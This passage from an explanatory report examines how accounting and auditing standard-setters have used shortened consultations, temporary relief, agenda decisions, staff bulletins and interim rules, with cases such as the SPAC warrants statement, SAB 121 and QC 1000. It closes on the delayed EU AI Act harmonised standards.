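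In December 2020 Congress extended the option to 1 January 2022 at the latest. The emergency had not ended by then, so the option expired on that date. If it had depended only on the emergency, banks could have kept using it into 2023.

### Lasting changes by the short route

The shortened consultation is also available for permanent changes. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), the IASB's sister board, used it in 2025 to amend its climate standard, IFRS S2, which requires companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. It published a draft on 28 April, allowed 60 days for comment and issued the amendments on 11 December, to apply from 2027.

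The ISSB gave companies relief on four points. Banks and other financial companies may count only the emissions they finance through loans and investments, leaving out those linked to derivatives and to some other activities, such as arranging share issues. In some cases they may also use a different system for sorting their customers by industry. Where a national authority requires it, companies may measure emissions by a method other than the ISSB's usual one, or use different figures to convert gases into carbon dioxide equivalents.

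None of these concessions expires. The last two mainly save companies from calculating the same thing twice, so a time limit would make little sense. The first removes information that some investors may want, so the case for reviewing it later is stronger. The 60-day comment period is still four times as long as the one the FASB allowed in 2009, but standard-setters could not argue that a mistake would soon lapse, as they could when they allowed two weeks for rent relief.

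### How long temporary measures lasted

| Measure | Time for comment | First end date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| IASB rent relief | 14 days | 30 June 2021 | Extended once, by a year |
| FASB relief for LIBOR | 32 days | 31 December 2022 | Extended once, by two years |
| Congress's delay of the credit-loss standard | None | 31 December 2020 or earlier | Extended once, by a year |
| IASB relief for LIBOR, second phase | 45 days | None | Ends as each contract leaves LIBOR |
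| FASB staff answer on rent | None | None | Never given an end date |
| IASB minimum-tax exception | 60 days | None | Never given an end date |

Each of the three measures with an expiry date was extended once and then lapsed on the new date. The IASB similarly let insurers postpone IFRS 9, the financial instruments standard, until 2021, and then until 2023 because the new insurance standard was late. A few well-known cases are not enough to show how often this happens, but they suggest that a first expiry date is usually too early and that a second one can be kept.

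The forecasts were wrong because the events behind them took longer than expected, and the relief did not cause any of the delays. The extensions also took fairly little time. The IASB took eight weeks to extend the rent relief, from its first meeting on the extension to the final text. The FASB took eight months to extend the LIBOR relief and finished uncomfortably close to the deadline, although companies had known since April 2022 what it intended.

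Because the relief had an expiry date, the boards had to defend it in public a second time, and those who wanted to keep it had to ask for an extension. Without an expiry date, those who want a measure to end have to persuade the board to act. The IASB set no expiry date for its October 2008 relief, which lasted until 2018, or for its stopgap on insurance, which lasted 18 years.

There is much less evidence of how the temporary measures affected companies' accounts than there is for the 2008 change. When the IASB asked ten investors in February 2021 whether the figures from tenants using the rent relief were useful, half had not yet seen any such accounts. The others said the figures were useful, though two wanted more detail. The board therefore extended the relief based mostly on arguments about the pandemic rather than evidence of how the relief had worked. Its procedures do not require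 it to check afterwards, because post-implementation reviews are compulsory only for new standards and major amendments.

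## Guidance issued without changing the standard

Standard-setters can skip much of their procedure if they answer a question about an existing rule instead of changing it. The FASB's staff did this during the pandemic when they answered a question about rent. But the FASB's staff positions of 2008 and 2009 could amend a standard, so they still required public comment. A body that only answers a question has to maintain that the rule already required the treatment it describes. Companies that had read the rule differently then appear to have been wrong, and they often object that the answer is really a new rule on which nobody consulted them.

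### The Emerging Issues Task Force

The FASB set up its Emerging Issues Task Force in 1984 because its own procedure could be too slow for new problems, according to the SEC Historical Society. The Task Force takes up narrow questions that it can analyse within existing rules. Its members include partners from the large audit firms, who tend to see new kinds of transactions early because several clients ask about them. If each firm worked out its own answer, companies with identical contracts could report different results for years before the board acted.

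In 2012 the Task Force had 13 members, and the FASB's technical director chaired it without a vote. It reached a consensus if no more than three members objected, so at least ten had to accept an answer. The FASB needs only four votes out of seven to issue a standard. A consensus takes effect only if the board ratifies it. The SEC can also speak at the meetings, and its chief accountant has said that he would challenge accounting that departed from a consensus. This gave the answers force in practice, although part-time volunteers wrote them.

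Because the bar was high, the Task Force could settle only questions on which practitioners largely agreed. According to an early account published by the SEC Historical Society, the Task Force had considered 200 issues by the late 1980s, reached a consensus on 131 and failed to reach one on 25. Other bodies had dealt with some of the remaining 44, and the rest were still open.

The Task Force has since moved closer to the ordinary procedure. The FASB now publishes the Task Force's proposals for comment, and a ratified consensus amends the FASB's rulebook. The Task Force saves time mainly by keeping questions narrow and giving the detailed work to specialists. Compliance Week reported that the board has reviewed the arrangement about every ten years since 1995. *FASB Selects 11 Professionals to Sit on Emerging Issues Task Force* (Bramwell, 2024) reports that in April 2024 the board appointed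 a new Task Force of 11 members with revised procedures, after companies and others suggested improvements.

### How a refusal to act became guidance

The IASB has a similar body, the IFRS Interpretations Committee, with 14 voting members. The IFRS Foundation's Handbook states that the Committee does not act as an "urgent issues group" and does not aim to produce an extensive set of detailed rules. When the Committee receives a question, it asks whether the problem is widespread, whether existing rules fail to provide an adequate basis for an answer, and whether a narrow change could solve it efficiently. If all three are true, it can draft a formal Interpretation, which becomes part of the standards, or recommend that the IASB make a narrow-scope amendment.

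When the IFRS Interpretations Committee decides that a question does not need a new rule, it publishes an agenda decision explaining why. The explanation often covers what the existing rule requires, so companies can get guidance on their accounts even though the rule has not changed. Ramassa and Quagli (2024), in *Interpreting IFRS*, counted 325 agenda decisions and only 23 Interpretations between 2002 and 2019. The decisions contained more and more explanation over that period, and Ramassa and Quagli attribute this to the Committee's wish to answer critics who wanted more help.

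The safeguards grew along with the content. The Committee did not ask for comments on agenda decisions until 2005, when it began allowing 30 days. Since 2013 it has normally allowed 60. It may not use an agenda decision to add or change requirements. Since 2020 the IASB has also had to consider each decision before publication. Members can object to the conclusion that no new rule is needed or to the conclusion that the decision leaves the requirements unchanged, and four objections block publication.

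On a full board of 14, that makes an agenda decision easier to block than an amendment. On the planned ten-member board, an agenda decision would be harder to block than an amendment, because as few as three members could stop one. The IASB would then have more reason to explain a rule instead of amending it.

The IASB's check came out of a dispute about whether companies had to follow agenda decisions. The Foundation used to describe the explanations in these decisions as "helpful, informative and persuasive", which suggested that companies could ignore them, while many audit firms and regulators treated them as compulsory. In *Due Process Handbook Review* (2019), the Foundation's staff argued that companies had to follow the explanations if their circumstances matched, because the explanations got their authority from the standards themselves. David Hardidge, an Australian specialist in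 financial reporting, calls an agenda decision a "mini-interpretation" that is mandatory by implication, according to INTHEBLACK, the magazine of the accounting body CPA Australia.

Critics thought the Committee's voting rule was inconsistent with this claim. A simple majority could finalise a decision, so eight members could declare a rule clear enough while six disagreed. The staff rejected a higher threshold for the Committee and instead proposed the IASB's check, which they estimated would have added an average of four weeks to the previous year's decisions.

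The Foundation had also proposed to say that agenda decisions often provided "new information", so that companies would not have to describe a change of method as the correction of an error. Critics asked how a decision could provide new information without adding to the rules, and the staff changed the phrase to "additional insights", which serves the same purpose. A company that changes its accounts because of an agenda decision has usually not made an error, and it is entitled to "sufficient time" to make the change. A group of regulators objected to the extra time, arguing that a rule that has always applied should apply at once. Their logic is sound, but applying the rule at once would penalise companies that had read an unclear rule in good faith.

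### The cloud software decision

In 2021 the Committee applied this procedure to the cost of adapting rented software that runs on the supplier's computers. Businesses increasingly rent such software, and they often pay large sums to adapt it to their needs before they can use it. Many recorded these costs as an asset and spread them over several years, as they would have done with software they owned.

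The IFRS Interpretations Committee published a tentative decision in December 2020. Its final text, *Configuration or Customisation Costs in a Cloud Computing Arrangement* (2021), starts from the rule that an asset is something a company controls. The supplier controls the software, so configuring or customising it often gives the customer no asset to record. An exception is work that produces, for instance, extra code that the customer controls. Otherwise the customer must record the cost as an expense when it receives the service, and that timing depends on who does the work.

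Suppose a company spends 30 on adapting software that it will rent for five years, and the work is finished early in the first year. Leaving the rent aside, the cost reduces profit as follows.

| Treatment of the 30 | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as the company's own asset | 6 | 6 |
| Software supplier does the work, which is inseparable from access to the software | 6 | 6 |
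| Software supplier does the work as a distinct service | 30 | 0 |
| A separate consultant does the work | 30 | 0 |

The Committee received 19 letters, and only five agreed with its analysis. The IFRS Foundation's *Comment letters on tentative agenda decision* (2021) summarises the objections, which came from audit firms, national standard-setters and companies. Hardidge called it "nonsensical" that the same work could be treated differently depending on who did it. Others pointed out that US rules allowed companies to spread many of these costs. The FASB had amended its standard in 2018 to allow this.

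The more fundamental complaint was that the Committee was making new rules. IAS 38, the standard on intangible assets, does not explain how a customer should tell one service from another, so the Committee turned to the revenue standard, IFRS 15, which explains this for sellers. In its letter, reproduced in the IFRS Foundation's *Comment letters* (2021), the Brazilian oil company Petrobras argued that neither standard required this step and that only an amendment or a formal Interpretation could introduce it. The audit firm EY agreed with the Committee about the asset but thought a company could reasonably decide that IFRS 15 did not apply, since it was written for sellers.

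The staff replied that companies must look to rules on similar matters when a standard has a gap, and that this is normal in a principles-based system. This reply addresses Petrobras's objection better than EY's. The existing rules required companies to look for similar cases but let each company judge which case to use, and the Committee's text left little room to choose differently. The Committee was mostly applying a definition when it considered whether the customer had an asset, but it came closer to writing a rule when it addressed when to report the cost.

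Thirteen of the 14 Committee members voted to finalise the decision, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Finalisation of agenda decision* (2021), and the IASB allowed it to go ahead in April. This was about four months after the tentative version, whereas an ordinary amendment might have taken a year or more. The staff clarified the text on outside consultants in response to the letters, but the main conclusions stayed the same.

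The decision officially changed nothing, but its effects were considerable. In New Zealand, the building company Fletcher Building had to review 599 cloud projects, with up to $75 million of recorded assets at stake, according to Reseller News' *NZX companies forced to write off millions of dollars of cloud investment*. The retailer The Warehouse Group was reviewing more than 70 arrangements. The dairy cooperative Fonterra did not need to change anything because it already read the rules the Committee's way. Its example supports the claim that the existing rules could produce this answer, but the number of companies that had to start reviews suggests the answer was far from obvious. Many were still working on their reviews in February 2022, so allowing "sufficient time" offset some of the speed the Committee had gained.

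The decision also did not fix the underlying problem. When the Committee approved it, it suggested that the IASB consider complaints about IAS 38 when next planning its work. The IASB later began a project on intangible assets. The IFRS Foundation's *Potential changes to some aspects of the definition and recognition requirements* (2026), written for that project, reports mixed views of the cloud decisions. Some companies found them clear, while others thought they misrepresented the economics. A few companies and audit firms had seen contracts written to help customers show control and so record an asset. A few companies that both buy and sell cloud software complained about the rule as buyers but, as sellers, said that their own customers controlled nothing. That inconsistency weakens the complaints, but it does not mean the decision gives a better picture of a company's finances. *Definition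 of intangible asset and supporting requirements*, a paper for July 2026, shows that the staff were still developing a new model, with cloud software as a test case, more than five years after the Committee had found the existing rules adequate.

### Warrants and the SEC's staff

SEC staff can act faster than either committee because they publish their views without consultation. In 2020 and early 2021, hundreds of special purpose acquisition companies, or SPACs, listed on American stock exchanges. A SPAC raises money from investors and then looks for a private company to merge with. It usually issues warrants too, which give the holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Most SPACs recorded the warrants as equity, so later changes in the warrants' value did not affect profit.

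On 12 April 2021, two senior SEC officials, John Coates and Paul Munter, published a statement on these warrants. The text, posted on the CLS Blue Sky Blog as *SEC Speaks on Accounting and Reporting Considerations for SPAC Warrants*, describes two common contract terms that rule out equity treatment. Under some contracts, the amount a warrant paid depended on who held it, a factor unrelated to the value of the shares. Under others, if a bidder bought more than half of the shares for cash, all warrant holders would receive cash, but only the shareholders who sold their shares would. In either case the warrant was a liability, and the company had to include changes in its fair value in profit.

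Suppose a SPAC has 10 million warrants worth $1 each, and news of a good merger raises their value to $3 each. Its profit does not change if it classifies the warrants as equity, but if it classifies them as a liability, it reports a $20 million loss, even though it has paid nothing and its prospects have improved.

The officials said in a footnote that the statement had "no legal force or effect" and created no new obligations. They also explained how a company that found a material error should correct its earlier accounts, and reminded companies to reconsider whether their internal controls were adequate. SEC staff review the documents that a company must file before it can sell shares, so a company waiting for that review has little reason to challenge their view, even though it is not binding. Two days after the statement, the law firm Davis Polk told clients in *SEC statement on accounting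 treatment of SPAC warrants* (2021) that it went against widespread practice and had already caused a pause in new offerings.

The first company restated its accounts nine days after the statement and disclosed a material weakness in its controls. Almost 500 companies eventually restated their accounts for warrants, according to the National Law Review. The staff read the contracts carefully and applied rules that were already in force. But when hundreds of companies and their auditors make the same mistake, the rule is probably hard to read. An ordinary amendment could have clarified it and set a date for the change. Because the staff held that the rule had always required this treatment, each company that had departed from it had to consider whether its published accounts were wrong.

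The cloud decision was milder in this respect. Reseller News reported that the audit firm Grant Thornton advised companies to treat the result as a change of accounting policy, not the correction of an error. Both treatments affected earlier years' figures, but only the SPACs had to tell investors to stop relying on figures already published. Many SPACs then looked for ways to rewrite their warrants so that they would count as equity again, according to the law firm White & Case. The statement improved compliance with the rule, but companies could also use it to work out which contract terms to remove.

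### Bulletin 121 and the question of what counts as a rule

The SEC's staff went further on 31 March 2022 with Staff Accounting Bulletin 121, which concerned companies that hold crypto-assets for their customers. A bank does not record shares it holds in custody on its own balance sheet, because they belong to its clients. The staff thought crypto-assets were different, because a thief who obtains the digital keys can take them irreversibly and it was unclear whether customers would get them back if the custodian failed. They therefore expected the custodian to record a liability equal to the fair value of the customers' crypto-assets, and a matching asset.

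If the bank from the earlier example, with assets of 1,000 and equity of 80, agreed to keep bitcoin worth 500 for its customers, the bulletin would raise its assets to 1,500 and add 500 to its liabilities. Its equity would stay at 80 but fall from 8% to 5.3% of its assets. Supervisors require banks to hold capital against assets on their balance sheets, so a service that earned a small fee could require a large amount of capital. Banks objected that the bulletin largely shut them out of the business and left it to less regulated companies.

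The staff had not held a public consultation, and existing standards did not mention such a liability. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce criticised the staff on the day of publication for making the change in a staff bulletin. She also pointed out that the SEC had helped create some of the legal uncertainty the staff relied on. The staff's concern was reasonable, because when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed that November, its customers could not get their money back. But the bulletin would not have applied to FTX, which did not file accounts with the SEC.

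Senator Cynthia Lummis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the bulletin was a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can then vote to overturn it. The SEC maintained that a staff bulletin was not a rule, but in October 2023 the GAO disagreed. The Act covers statements of general application and future effect that interpret policy as well as those that prescribe it, so calling the bulletin an interpretation did not exempt it. The GAO's finding allowed Congress to vote on overturning the bulletin but did not itself cancel it.

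In May 2024 the House voted 228 to 182 and the Senate 60 to 38 to overturn the bulletin. President Biden vetoed the resolution, and in July the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto. In September Munter, by then the SEC's chief accountant, said that the staff had not objected when certain banks with strong legal protections for customers left the assets off their balance sheets. The staff had reached these views through consultations with individual companies, so a competitor could not see all the facts behind an exemption.

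The bulletin lasted less than three years. On 23 January 2025, three days after the change of administration, the staff withdrew it in Bulletin 122, again without consultation. Companies returned to the ordinary rules on uncertain losses, which generally require a liability only if a loss is probable and the company can estimate it. When staff can adopt a position without a public process, their successors can drop it just as easily. Congress then made the old position harder to restore with a law on stablecoins that July, which barred the SEC and bank supervisors from requiring banks to record customers' digital assets as liabilities.

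### The FASB's crypto standard

The FASB addressed a different question about crypto-assets in the same years, and it took the ordinary route.

| | Bulletin 121 | FASB crypto standard |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Crypto-assets held for customers | Crypto-assets a company owns |
| Public comment | None | 75 days |
| Issued | 31 March 2022 | 13 December 2023 |
| Compulsory for | Periods ending after 15 June 2022 | Financial years starting after 15 December 2024 |
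| Outcome | Withdrawn in January 2025 | Still in force |

Before the standard, American companies treated bitcoin like a trademark. They recorded it at cost, wrote it down if its price fell below that, and could not record a recovery until they sold it. If a company bought bitcoin for 100 and the price fell to 60 and then rose to 120, the company would still report it at 60. Accountants had arrived at this treatment by applying existing rules on intangible assets, which were not written with bitcoin in mind.

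The FASB declined to take up the subject in 2020, when few companies held much crypto. It added a project in May 2022, after many people asked for one in its consultation on future work, and published a draft in March 2023. Under the final standard, the company in the example reports its bitcoin at 120 and includes the gain of 20 in profit. The standard covers only assets that meet a list of tests, which excludes non-fungible tokens, for example. The board issued it 19 months after adding the project and allowed companies to adopt it early.

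The comparison somewhat favors the FASB, because companies that owned crypto wanted its change, while custodians fought the bulletin. A proposal to put customers' assets on banks' balance sheets would have met opposition by any route. But a consultation would have made the staff answer the banks' objection about capital before the bulletin took effect, instead of negotiating exceptions more than two years later. The staff could also have asked the FASB to take up custody as an urgent project.

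The IASB's Interpretations Committee answered the question about companies' own crypto-assets for companies using international standards in June 2019, more than four years before American companies had their new rule. Its agenda decision concluded that cryptocurrencies are inventory if a company holds them for sale in the ordinary course of business, and otherwise intangible assets under IAS 38. But the Committee had to base its answer on a standard written before cryptocurrencies existed. Under IAS 38, a company may record a rise in the price of its bitcoin above cost if there is an active market, but it never includes that gain in profit, even when it sells the bitcoin.

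## Interim rules and rapid rewrites in auditing

The SEC's staff and the IFRS Interpretations Committee could answer urgent questions from existing rules, but a new standard-setter has none of its own. When Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, listed companies still needed annual audits and their auditors had to know which standards to follow. In April 2003 the board adopted the profession's existing standards on an interim basis. Within a year it also wrote a demanding new standard on companies' internal controls. That standard lasted three years, and some of the interim ones are still in force.

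### Borrowed standards

Before 2003, the auditing profession set its own standards for audits of listed companies through the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Gary Gensler, who advised Senator Paul Sarbanes on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and chaired the SEC from 2021, called the relationships behind this system "too clubby" in the SEC's *Opening Statement on Auditing Standards and Rules*. Congress wanted an independent board to write better standards, but for practical reasons let it start with the AICPA's.

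In a release of 18 April 2003 (reprinted in AICPA, 2004), the PCAOB adopted the auditing standards as they stood two days earlier, along with the profession's rules on ethics, independence and quality control inside audit firms. The law let the SEC approve all of these without the usual rulemaking steps. Moving quickly carried little risk because auditors already knew the standards. A gap in the standards would have caused serious trouble, since the SEC accepted only audit reports stating that the auditor had followed generally accepted standards.

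The board said it had not decided whether any of the interim standards should become permanent. It promised to draw up a schedule for reviewing each one, after which it would adopt, change or repeal it. The release set no deadline for finishing the review, so any standard the board never reviewed would stay in force.

### Two decades of interim rules

By Gensler's count, the board updated only five of the 49 interim standards in the 19 years after the Act, or about one every four years (Ho (2024), in *SEC Chair Gensler Praises Current PCAOB Members, Criticizes Past Boards*). He had earlier said that 42 of the 49 were still in use when he joined the SEC, which implies that seven were not, but on either count most of the interim standards remained.

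Many of these standards were already old when the board adopted them. The "going concern" standard, which covers an auditor's duty to consider whether a company can stay in business, dates from 1989. The AICPA meanwhile updated many of its standards for private companies. Audits of listed companies therefore followed versions that the AICPA had since replaced, the opposite of what Congress had intended.

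It is hard to say how much harm this did, but the effects of one replacement give some evidence. Auditing Standard No. 18 eventually replaced the PCAOB's interim standard on related parties, which covered a company's dealings with its directors, major owners and their relatives. *Economic Consequences of Auditing Standards* compares matched pairs of companies over six years around the change. Related-party dealings fell and audit fees rose, with larger effects at small companies, particularly those whose auditors were not among the four biggest firms. The big firms had already improved their procedures before the board acted. If that pattern is general, outdated standards did most of their damage among the clients of smaller audit firms.

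The pace changed after the SEC replaced four of the board's five members, shortly before 2022. In 2022 the new chair, Erica Williams, said that "far too many" interim standards remained unchanged (*PCAOB Chair Williams Remarks on 20th Anniversary of Sarbanes-Oxley Act*). By November 2024 the board had updated 18 of them, roughly six a year, leaving 26. One new standard, AS 1000, merged several of the most basic duties and cut the time for completing an audit file from 45 days to 14, CFO Dive reported. Companies and auditors complained about the volume and speed of the changes.

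That burst of rewrites left some interim standards in place. In November 2026, under a new board, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* described them as still in effect "substantially in the form adopted". The staff were reading feedback and drawing up project plans on fraud, illegal acts and going concern, and expected to have a proposal on auditor independence in early 2027. The agenda gives no completion dates, so the 1989 going concern standard will almost certainly still apply for some time.

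Interim rules persist when no date forces a review, because replacing one takes staff time and invites opposition, while leaving it alone requires no decision and rarely makes news. Audit documentation was an exception. In June 2004, only 14 months after borrowing the old standards, the board adopted a new standard on the records auditors must keep and amended the related interim standard, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2004). No expiry date required this, but Congress had ordered the board to make auditors keep their papers for seven years, and Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had become notorious for shredding documents. The order and the recent scandal created the pressure that a deadline would have. The 2022 programme also began without a date, but its pace depended on who was running the SEC and the PCAOB.

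An ordinary expiry date would have been dangerous for these auditing standards. When the IASB's rent relief expired, companies went back to the normal leases standard, but an expired auditing standard would have left auditors with no standard to fall back on. The board needed deadlines for deciding whether to keep, change or repeal each standard, preferably spread over several years. At its 2022 to 2024 pace, it could have dealt with all 49 in about eight years.

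### Auditing Standard No. 2

Internal controls are the checks a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. For example, one employee may enter a supplier's invoice while another approves the payment. Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires managers to assess these controls each year and an independent auditor to report on them. The PCAOB wrote Auditing Standard No. 2 for this new kind of audit, and auditors of larger listed companies first applied it to financial years ending in November 2004.

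The standard required auditors to give one opinion on the managers' assessment and another on the controls. They had to follow each major type of transaction through the company's systems from start to finish, and test the controls over every significant account every year. An auditor who had found a payroll system sound for several years still had to gather new evidence on it each year. Auditors' own tests had to provide the main evidence, so they could rely only to a limited extent on work by the company's staff.

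Early research found significant increases in audit fees and in the time auditors took to report. Alan Beller, a senior SEC official, spoke of "unexpectedly high costs" in a December 2005 speech cited in the SEC's study of Section 404 (SEC, 2009). Some of the cost came from setting up and documenting controls for the first time, which companies would have had to do under any standard. The standard's detail probably added to the cost. Auditors who knew that the new board would inspect their work had good reason to test too much rather than too little.

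### The 2007 rewrite

The PCAOB proposed a replacement for Auditing Standard No. 2 in December 2006. The new standard, No. 5, applied to financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007, three years after No. 2 had taken effect. Auditors no longer had to give a separate opinion on the managers' assessment. The standard required them to start from the accounts as a whole, work down to the places where a serious error was most likely, and concentrate their testing there. They could also rely more on other people's work and on what they had learned in previous years. If a company had a routine payroll and a few large construction contracts with profits that depended on estimates, an auditor could now spend less time on the payroll and more on the contracts. The SEC issued its own guidance for managers in June 2007.

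The SEC's study included a survey of financial executives about their companies' spending before and after these reforms. The figures below cover companies that needed both the managers' assessment and the auditor's report.

| Cost per company | Year before the reforms | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, mean | $2.87 million | $2.33 million | −19% |
| Total, median | $1.19 million | $1.04 million | −13% |
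| Audit fees for internal controls, mean | $821,000 | $652,000 | −21% |
| Audit fees for internal controls, median | $358,000 | $311,000 | −13% |
| Outside vendors, mean | $438,000 | $311,000 | −29% |

The executives expected the mean total to fall further, to $2.03 million, in the year then in progress. Audit fees, which No. 5 affected most directly, accounted for just under a third of the first year's fall of $540,000. The rest came from lower spending on vendors and lower other costs, mainly the companies' own staff time. The SEC's guidance to managers may have contributed as much to these other savings as the new auditing standard did.

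Companies also become more efficient with practice, which would have lowered costs without any reform. The SEC therefore compared companies at the same stage. Companies in their second year of control audits spent significantly less after the reforms than second-year companies had before. For companies in their first year, the results were mixed and the fall in the mean was not statistically significant. The rewrite seems to have reduced the yearly cost of the audits but not the cost of getting started.

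Academic studies of audit fees support this. Wang and Zhou (2012), in *The Impact of PCAOB Auditing Standard No. 5 on Audit Fees*, found that fees fell when companies moved to the new standard, with no evidence that audit quality declined. Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon (2010), in *The Regulation of Public Company Auditing*, found that fees tracked a client's fraud risk under No. 5 but not under No. 2. Compared with what they would have paid under the old standard, low-risk clients paid less and high-risk clients paid more. Doogar and colleagues interpret this as overregulation after a political crisis, followed by reform. *The Effect of Auditing Standard No. 5 on Audit Report Lags*, which covers 2006 to 2011, found that auditors also finished sooner, though mostly at companies with sound controls.

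The standard's effect is hard to isolate because a deep recession began and the PCAOB changed how it inspected audit firms at about the same time. Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau (2023) therefore examined all three together in *The Impact of PCAOB Auditing Standard No. 5, the PCAOB Inspection Regime*. Companies short of money may have bargained harder with their auditors, so part of the fall in average fees may be unrelated to the standard. The recession is a poorer explanation for the closer link between fees and fraud risk, which a risk-based standard should produce.

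The benefits were harder to measure. In the SEC's survey, 73% of executives said that Section 404 had improved their company's controls, and 48% said it had improved the company's ability to prevent and detect fraud. Most saw no effect on their company's ability to raise capital. A majority of those who answered an optional question thought the costs outweighed the benefits, though opinion was more favourable after 2007. SEC staff also interviewed 30 lenders, analysts, rating agencies and investors, who generally said the requirement had made them more confident in companies' accounts.

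### Who got a correction and who got an exemption

The PCAOB could correct Auditing Standard No. 2 quickly because the standard's costs were visible and the SEC pressed for change. Listed companies publish what they pay their auditors, so the rise in fees soon became public, and the PCAOB could not ignore the SEC, which approves its standards. The SEC's survey came more than a year after the rewrite, so it could confirm that costs had fallen but did not prompt the change.

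Smaller companies are a counterexample. The SEC repeatedly postponed the auditor's report for companies with less than about $75 million of publicly traded shares. During the rewrite, the SBA Office of Advocacy (2007), which represents small businesses inside the US government, held a roundtable on the proposals and acknowledged the effort to make them cheaper for small companies. The Accountant reported that the SEC then proposed another year's delay, until December 2009, to finish studying the costs and benefits. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies, so they never tried the improved standard, even though regulators had collected data and were under heavy pressure.

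SEC staff concluded in 2011 that costs had declined for mid-sized companies that already had these audits, and that there was no case for removing the requirement for them (Insurance Journal, 2011). Experience probably explains the difference, because companies that follow a rule can show which parts of it waste money, while those that have never followed it can only forecast. A forecast of high costs is mostly an argument for delay. The SEC warned that it could not use its survey to estimate costs for companies that had yet to comply.

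### QC 1000

The interim rules on quality control govern how an audit firm manages its people, accepts clients and checks its own work. The PCAOB began replacing them in 2019, and the replacement, QC 1000, has had a troubled history.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | Board asks for views on a new approach |
| November 2022 | Board publishes its proposal |
| May 2024 | Board adopts QC 1000 |
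| September 2024 | SEC approves it by 3–2 |
| August 2025 | Board postpones it by a year |
| June 2026 | Board proposes amendments, with 30 days for comment |
| September 2026 | Board adopts them unanimously |
| November 2026 | SEC approves them |
| 15 December 2026 | QC 1000 due to take effect |

The 2024 version required each firm to identify the risks to the quality of its audits, design responses to them and evaluate the system every year. A firm that audited more than 100 listed companies also had to appoint at least one independent person to review its evaluation. Peirce (2024), the SEC commissioner who had criticised the staff's crypto bulletin, agreed that the old rules needed replacing but voted against a standard that she said "still needs work". Audit firms and the US Chamber of Commerce argued that the independent reviewer was not a logical outgrowth of the 2022 proposal, meaning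 that the public had not had a fair chance to comment on it. A second round of comment on this provision alone might have saved time.

The postponement kept the 2003 rules in force for another year (Bramwell, 2025, *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year*). *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (Lynn, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had pushed for the delay after hearing from audit firms. The CFA Institute (2025) accepted that some firms needed more time but feared the delay was a tactic to let a newly appointed board withdraw the standard. The SEC then removed four of the board's five members and appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chairman, according to the law firm Parker Poe.

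The new board kept the core of the standard. In June 2026 it said that firms had found some provisions unclear and more expensive than expected, and that its changes were "not a retreat" (PCAOB, *Supplemental Request for Comment*). Firms that do no audits under PCAOB standards no longer have to design a system they will never use, which seems reasonable. Firms may also choose the date of their yearly evaluation, and must keep the records for five years instead of seven (PCAOB, 2026).

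The board also dropped the requirement for an independent reviewer, and investors objected. Ho (2026) describes the dispute in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*. Jeffrey Mahoney, of the Council of Institutional Investors, argued that the board had overstated the cost by comparing the role with directorships at America's largest companies, and had overlooked the growing risk from private equity firms buying into audit firms. Logothetis replied that a reviewer whom the firm chooses, pays and can dismiss has reason not to challenge it. That is true, but it is as much a reason to make the reviewer more independent as to abolish the role. George Botic, another board member, voted for the package but would have preferred to keep the requirement for the five firms that audit more than 500 companies. He doubted that anyone could quantify the costs and benefits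 with much confidence.

The SEC approved the amendments less than five months after they were proposed, so pressure from a regulator and the firms was enough to produce a quick correction without data from a standard in use. Such data would have helped the board decide what to correct. After 2007, researchers could check whether cheaper control audits were also worse, because auditors had worked under both standards. They cannot test the independent reviewer in the same way, because the board abolished the role before any firm had to fill it.

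## How AI standards bodies have tried to go faster

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It puts duties on companies whose AI systems could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, but it left most of the technical detail to standards that did not yet exist. The bodies writing those standards missed two deadlines, and in October 2025 they cut steps from their procedure, much as the accounting boards had done. EU lawmakers then postponed the duties. Officials in Brussels and Washington have so far relied on voluntary commitments for the most capable general-purpose models, since these are quicker to write than standards, though they are also easier to abandon.

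### What a harmonised standard does

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a product following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities.

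Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. Article 17 requires the company to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. If the company follows a cited standard, a regulator has to show that its procedures are inadequate; otherwise, the company has to persuade the regulator that they are good enough. Following the standard is voluntary, but few companies will want to prove compliance another way.

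Two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act. Their members come from 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The Commission has asked them to cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
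|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission lists the legal requirements to cover | Commission |
| Drafting | Experts appointed by national bodies write the text | The experts, by consensus |
| Public enquiry | Anyone in a member country can comment | National bodies, by vote |
| Revision | The experts answer the comments | The experts, by consensus |
| Formal vote | National bodies accept or reject the revised text | National bodies, by vote |
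| Citation | Commission checks the text against the Act | Commission |

To pass the enquiry, a draft needs the support of enough national bodies, and those bodies must also represent enough of the population.

The European Commission may not rewrite a standard's technical content, but it can refuse to cite the standard. The Act also allows it to write its own "common specifications". In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as observers and took no part in the drafting. It also told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications, though it might issue guidance to cover gaps. If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a citation, the Commission must keep, restrict or withdraw it.

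### Why the AI work ran late

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts were drafting for a law that was still changing. The first deadline was April 2025, and a revised request in June 2025 set a new one of August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

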